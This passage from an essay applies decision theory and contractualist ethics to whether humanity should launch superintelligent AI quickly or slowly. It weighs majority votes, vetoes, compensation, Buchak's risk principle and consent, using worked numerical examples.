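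A coin toss greatly exaggerates the danger of waiting, and the conflict takes a different form with more realistic odds. Suppose everyone has the same 8% chance of dying during a ten-year delay, after which the launch is safe, while launching now carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. Survivors get the same life either way, one so long that the ten-year wait makes no meaningful difference. People who care only about themselves should all prefer to launch now, whatever their attitude to risk, because a 95% chance of the long life is better than a 92% chance.

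A planner might still want to wait. With the delay, she can be almost certain that 92% of people will get the long life, while an immediate launch puts everyone at risk together. If she applies Ana's square root to the total, counting a long life for everyone as 1, the launch scores 0.95 and the delay scores √0.92 ≈ 0.96. In a population of people like Ana, the planner would be applying their own risk aversion to the total, yet she would choose the delay when every one of them prefers the launch.

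In this example, the planner can't both respect a unanimous preference to launch and count everyone dying together as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. But if people themselves care whether humanity survives, the preference to launch may not be unanimous.

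## What follows if most people prefer slower AI

Suppose most people in the world prefer slower, safer AI, and would still prefer it after learning the odds, the possible lifespans and the likely number of deaths during a delay. Pollsters haven't shown this. If it is true, fast AI fails the preference-based test, and its defenders can't say that it benefits everyone by each person's own standards.

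If most people prefer slower AI, defenders of fast AI lose their easiest argument, which is that fast AI is an ex ante Pareto improvement, meaning that everyone prefers the prospects it gives them. With that argument, they didn't have to weigh one person's gains against another's losses or tell anyone that she is wrong about her own life. Now they would have to do at least one of those things.

Slower AI also fails the test, because one person who prefers an earlier launch is enough to fail it. Someone with a year to live, for example, may want a launch today at almost any risk.

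A policy that fails the Pareto test can still be right, but it needs another justification. Almost every tax and every new airport fails, because it leaves somebody with a prospect they like less than the old one. Failing the test also doesn't mean that fast and slow AI are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either, such as an extra $10 for everybody, would make it the better of the two. But the dying man would still want the launch and the majority would still want the delay, so the Pareto test would still rank neither above the other. Choosing between them requires another rule.

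### One hundred people

The candidates give different answers even in a simple hypothetical population of 100 people who know the odds, care only about themselves and value every year of life equally. Hugo and nine others have one year left to live, and the other 90 have 40 years. A launch has an 80% chance of giving everyone 100 more years and a 20% chance of killing everyone at once.

Hugo's group and 35 of the healthy people are risk-neutral, so the launch is worth 80 years to each of them. The remaining 55 are cautious in the way Bob was. They use Buchak's formula with r(p) = p⁵, which makes the launch worth

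$$0.8^5\times 100\approx 33\text{ years}$$

to each of them, less than the 40 they already have. This is a lot of caution, though perhaps not an unreasonable amount. They would want an 87% chance of success before risking 40 years to get 80.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose only what nobody disprefers | Neither option |
| Majority vote | Slower path, by 55 to 45 |
| Veto for anyone the launch endangers | Slower path |
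| Compensation for those who refuse | Launch, if the other 45 can pay |
| Average attitude to risk | Launch permitted |
| Most cautious reasonable attitude, on behalf of one healthy stranger | Slower path |
| The same attitude, on behalf of someone who might be any of the 100 | Launch |
| Largest total of expected years | Launch |

### Votes and vetoes

A majority vote ignores how much each voter has at stake. If the slower path wins, Hugo loses 79 expected years, while each cautious voter gains about 7 years by her own valuation.

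Repeated votes could also postpone a launch forever. Bostrom describes this danger in a footnote about who controls the decision. If those in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, they may favour waiting for decades, and by then a new group of healthy people will have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body could keep delaying the launch. An electorate could too, since most voters are healthy at any given time.

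Haggstrom demands informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which would block the launch here because only 45 people agree to it. But if "solid" means two thirds, and delaying AI needed the same level of support, the 55 wouldn't be enough to delay it either. When neither side can reach the threshold, the default applies. Haggstrom has made waiting the default, and that choice needs its own defence.

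The cautious 55 might object to voting altogether, on the grounds that no one should face a one in five chance of death because others outvoted her. Contractualists, who think rules must be justifiable to each person who lives under them, take this complaint seriously. The simplest way to address it is to give a veto to anyone the launch would put at risk.

But a general veto over risk would be unworkable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that driving to work might cause an accident if the brakes fail, and that using an electrical appliance might start a fire. If everyone at risk had a veto, nobody could do either. Contractualists therefore usually ask whether someone could reasonably reject a risk. Cars benefit almost everyone, and each trip adds a tiny danger. The launch is much easier to reject, because the danger is large and the 55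 have already counted their own share of the benefits.

The harder problem is that Hugo, who faces certain death on the slower path, would also want a veto. If the delay counts as putting him at risk, he can block it, and then neither option is allowed.

### Paying people to accept the risk

In this population, those who want the launch could, at least on paper, win the agreement of those who don't by compensating them. A cautious person would value the launch at 40 years if success were worth about 122 years to her instead of 100. To provide this, the other 45 people would each have to give up the equivalent of 27 years after a successful launch, leaving them with 73. An 80% chance of 73 years is worth 58 to them, so they would still want to go ahead. Everyone would then prefer the launch, and it would pass the preference-based test.

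Nobody can give another person years of life, so compensation would have to take some other form, such as wealth or a better life in other ways. Whether people would accept it depends on why they prefer slower AI. Enough compensation would persuade someone with Bob's kind of caution, but no number of extra years would persuade someone with the "full cup" view. She would have to be promised a much better life and believe the promise.

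People often justify risky activities partly by compensating the victims, and Endörfer examines what contractualists should think we owe them. A driver's insurance can pay the person he injures, but if the launch causes extinction, nobody will be left to pay or be paid. People could be compensated only for bearing the risk, so the launch lacks a justification that driving has.

Compensating Hugo for a delay is just as difficult, because money isn't much use to a man with a year to live. A government could spend more on treating his disease, which would help him if it worked in time.

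### Choosing for a stranger

All these rules depend on somebody having asked people what they want, but a planner will never know the attitudes of eight billion individuals. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes a rule for acting on behalf of people whose attitudes are unknown.

Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly help a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm, leaving him in moderate pain. Buchak thinks the acquaintance could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that you should choose ice for him unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because you don't know whether he would take the risk.

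She draws a rule from such cases, which she calls the Risk Principle. When choosing for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident does not have a reasonable attitude in this sense, even if their choices are perfectly consistent.

Buchak's rule treats attitudes to risk differently from tastes. If you are buying ice cream for a stranger and learn that most people like chocolate, you might well buy chocolate. But Buchak says you shouldn't be swayed by learning that most people would take a risk if a sizeable minority wouldn't. So even if the polls were reversed and 55% of people wanted the launch, under her rule a planner still couldn't gamble with the life of a stranger who might be in the other 45%.

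Buchak leaves open whether knowing someone's preference is enough or whether the person has to consent. For AI, a poll could show what people prefer, but getting their consent would take something like a referendum.

Buchak offers an explanation of why we can blame a planner for too much boldness but not for too much caution, although Thoma (2022) complains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak doesn't. On Buchak's account, when a choice turns out worse for someone than the alternative would have, the planner owes that person a reason, and the worse the person's position, the stronger the reason must be. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer to a man in agony, while "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a better answer to a man whose moderate pain you failed to relieve.

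But that explanation doesn't always favour waiting. Hugo will be dead in a year on the slower path, so he can demand a strong reason from whoever chose it. Even under the most cautious attitude in the example, the launch is worth 33 years to him, while waiting is worth one. Hecht (2021, *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*) argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a bigger gamble for another person than expected value would justify, and that this seems easier to defend when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. Choosing the launch for Hugo is easier still to defend, because it also has the higher expected value.

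Buchak's larger project is to work out how a society should share benefits. She asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where each person has an equal chance of being anyone. She assumes they all have the most cautious attitude towards risk that is reasonable. The interests of people who are worse off therefore count for more, because a cautious person most wants to avoid being one of them.

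In the population of 100, someone behind the veil has a 10% chance of being in Hugo's group. The slower path gives her one year for sure and a 90% chance of 39 more, so it is worth

$$1+0.9^5\times 39\approx 24\text{ years}$$

to her. The launch is worth 33. The same caution that favours waiting on behalf of a healthy stranger favours launching on behalf of everyone, because behind the veil the slower path is a gamble too.

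This result depends on the large number of dying people in the example. In the real world, fewer than one person in 100 dies each year. If only one of the 100 were in Hugo's position, the slower path would be worth about 38 years behind the veil and would be the better option.

The calculation also goes further than Buchak, who considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel, in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, argues that extending her method to uncertain prospects can lead a planner to choose an option that every rational person affected would reject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects as untenable the starting assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

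### The average attitude

If neither one bold person nor one timid person should decide for everyone, a planner might look for a compromise. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2020) objects to contractualist views that set a single limit on acceptable risk, because people with different attitudes to risk could reasonably reject that limit. Scharding instead proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below the level it sets.

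Suppose the planner averages the exponents in people's risk functions. Forty-five people have an exponent of 1 and 55 have an exponent of 5, so the average is 3.2. For a healthy person with that attitude, the launch is worth

$$0.8^{3.2}\times 100\approx 49\text{ years}$$

which is more than 40. The average person would accept a risk of up to 25%, while the cautious 55 would accept no more than 17%. At the actual risk of 20%, the launch is therefore permissible even though most people refuse it.

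The result depends on which average the planner uses. If the planner used the median person's attitude to risk, the limit would be 17% and the launch would be forbidden. In real populations, either kind of average would probably lean towards caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence from laboratories and real economic behaviour, and concludes that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations.

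Scharding's original objection seems to apply to this rule too. A cautious person can say that a limit of 25% reflects other people's boldness, which is no reason for her to face a danger she finds unacceptable. The rule is still useful as a compromise, because everyone's attitude to risk affects the limit. But it only permits the launch, so a planner who follows it still needs a reason to go ahead.

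### Must a planner respect attitudes to risk?

Thoma asks whether a person's attitude to risk deserves any deference. Her example is a patient who values every year of life equally and must choose between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten his life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all, an average loss of 1.8 years. She asks whether someone choosing for him should pick the first treatment if he would.

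There are three main positions on which attitude to risk a decision-maker may use: any reasonable one, including her own; only one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality; or only the patient's. Intuition doesn't settle the matter, because Buchak finds deference to the patient obvious, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to be more careful with other people's lives than they would be themselves. A planner who defers also faces the conflicts that Cibinel and others have proved.

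Thoma thinks the answer depends on what attitudes to risk are. If some people care about safety for its own sake, gambling with their lives is bad for them even when they win. Their attitude is then part of what they want, and any reason to respect their other wishes is also a reason to respect this one. But if an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing other things, as Buchak believes, then a planner who gambles on someone's behalf and wins has given that person everything they wanted.

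Thoma compares this second kind of attitude to a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. Someone who picks up the right-hand one for you does not wrong you. Thoma adds that attitudes to risk may matter more than such a habit, for example because they are part of someone's character. Even so, a cautious person might be content for someone acting on his behalf to take more risks.

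If Thoma is right, a theorist who wants to overrule the 55 has a better case against some of them than against others. Bob's caution is a way of pursuing years of life, and the theorist could argue that she is pursuing them for him by another reasonable route. She can't say this to Alice, who thinks 40 years contain most of the value of a life. Alice's refusal reflects what she wants, so anyone who defers to people's ends should respect it, whatever attitudes to risk turn out to be.

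The case for deference is also stronger when a planner stands in for someone who would normally decide for himself, as a relative does for an unconscious patient. No individual has had the power to decide when the world launches superintelligence, so a government that chooses the date is not standing in for anyone in that sense. But it can still have a duty to stay neutral between people's different ideas of a good life, which is another ground for deference that Thoma discusses.

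### Surgery on the whole ward

Bostrom introduced the heart surgery analogy to replace a Russian roulette analogy. It is clearly better in one respect, because a heart patient who refuses surgery still has heart disease, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

Surgery differs from an AI launch in who decides. A surgeon can operate on the patients who agree and send the others home. For surgery to resemble a launch, the surgeon would have to operate on everyone in the ward at once, including both Hugo and a woman with a mild complaint, as well as their visitors. The operation would have a 20% chance of killing everybody in the building, and Hugo's consent wouldn't cover the visitors.

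Bostrom again answers that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who ought to make it. He also expects that processes that are far from ideal and not fully legitimate will determine what happens. He thinks the practical question is how people with some influence might improve the result.

That protects his arithmetic but not the analogy. We approve of risky operations largely because the patients have agreed to them. A surgeon who performed one on an unwilling patient would be committing an assault, even if it raised the patient's life expectancy. (Doctors do operate without consent in emergencies, when the patient is unconscious and nobody can ask. People can be asked about AI.)

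Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he considers shockingly elitist. He is also unimpressed by Bostrom's remark that the paper explores only one perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others draw from the paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

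He worries about readers with power. He names Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who he fears might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone's permission and find encouragement in the paper. This concern applies even if Bostrom's numbers are right, because a correct estimate of what is good for people doesn't authorise a company to act on it.

### Waiting also leaves people to die

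The principle that no one should impose risks on people without their consent supports going slower only if waiting is a safe baseline, and Bostrom insists that it isn't. Some of the people who died during a delay would presumably have refused it if asked. A rule against leaving people in danger without their consent would count against both going slower and going faster.

Those who favour waiting can reply that allowing ordinary deaths is different from creating a new danger. A developer who delays a launch doesn't give Hugo his disease, but one who launches a system that kills the visitors has killed people who would otherwise have gone home. Most people accept some distinction of this kind. They think a surgeon may not kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others, even though refusing means more deaths.

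Hugo replies that a government that delays a launch does more than fail to help him, because it stops somebody else from helping. Holding back a lifeguard seems much worse than not attempting a rescue yourself. But this lifeguard's boat has a one in five chance of killing everyone on the beach, and people may stop a rescuer who would endanger them. It seems to me that this supports delay only if the danger is serious, since a one in a billion chance wouldn't justify holding the lifeguard back.

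How much difference must the distinction make? Take the earlier example in which 8% of people would die during a ten-year delay that makes the launch safe, while launching now carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. Suppose a death from the launch counts as much as w ordinary deaths. If we count only deaths, waiting is better when

$$5w>8,\quad\text{that is,}\quad w>1.6$$

Hugo might say that his own death in a failed launch shouldn't count extra, because he wanted to take the risk. If only the deaths of the 55% who refused count extra, w has to be above about 2.1. Someone who thinks that creating a danger is twice as bad as leaving one in place would then be close to indifferent. At a 1% risk, w has to be at least 8 even if everyone's death counts extra. If the risk were above 8%, the distinction wouldn't be needed, because a launch would cause more expected deaths than the delay.

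Haggstrom's default needs this defence, which can justify asking for consent before a launch without asking for it before a delay. The defence is stronger the more dangerous the launch is and the more the delay improves safety. If a delay made AI no safer, people would die during it with no benefit in return.

### What a welfare theorist may still say

A theorist who favours speed can accept all this and still argue with the majority. Her least paternalistic argument is that people won't get the delay they are voting for. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Countries might sign an agreement and then cheat in secret, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. Enforcing a pause might require powers that push the world towards totalitarian rule, and a temporary measure could become permanent. People who prefer a well-run delay to a launch might still prefer a launch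 to a delay that goes wrong in one of these ways. The theorist has to show that the available kinds of delay are that bad, and compare them with an equally realistic launch, since a developer rushing to beat its rivals may launch a different system from the one in her model.

She might instead appeal to people who are badly off. Many theories of justice give extra weight to their interests, and Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor should generally want one. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. On this view, a healthy majority that votes for delay is protecting its own good prospects by worsening Hugo's.

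This is a serious charge, but mortality tables alone would not prove it. The theorist would have to show that the new treatments would reach the poor, and that poor people who understood the odds would want the gamble. She would also have to explain why Hugo's need gives him a claim to a cure that endangers others, since a patient who needs a kidney has a strong claim to help but not to one of his neighbour's kidneys.

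Finally, she can say that the majority's attitude to risk makes people lose too many years of life. She would need evidence that the odds and the extra years are roughly as she claims, and a reason to use her attitude to risk instead of theirs. Thoma's argument might supply that reason in Bob's case, but it supplies none for people who don't want the extra years, or who care about their grandchildren and later generations.

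Even if the theorist shows that the launch is better for people than they think, she still needs permission to act on it, just as a doctor who is right that a patient needs a bypass still needs the patient's consent. Voters sometimes hand decisions to experts, as when they let a central bank set interest rates, and an informed majority could let a panel of experts choose the launch date. The theorist is free to campaign for that, but she doesn't have permission until she wins.
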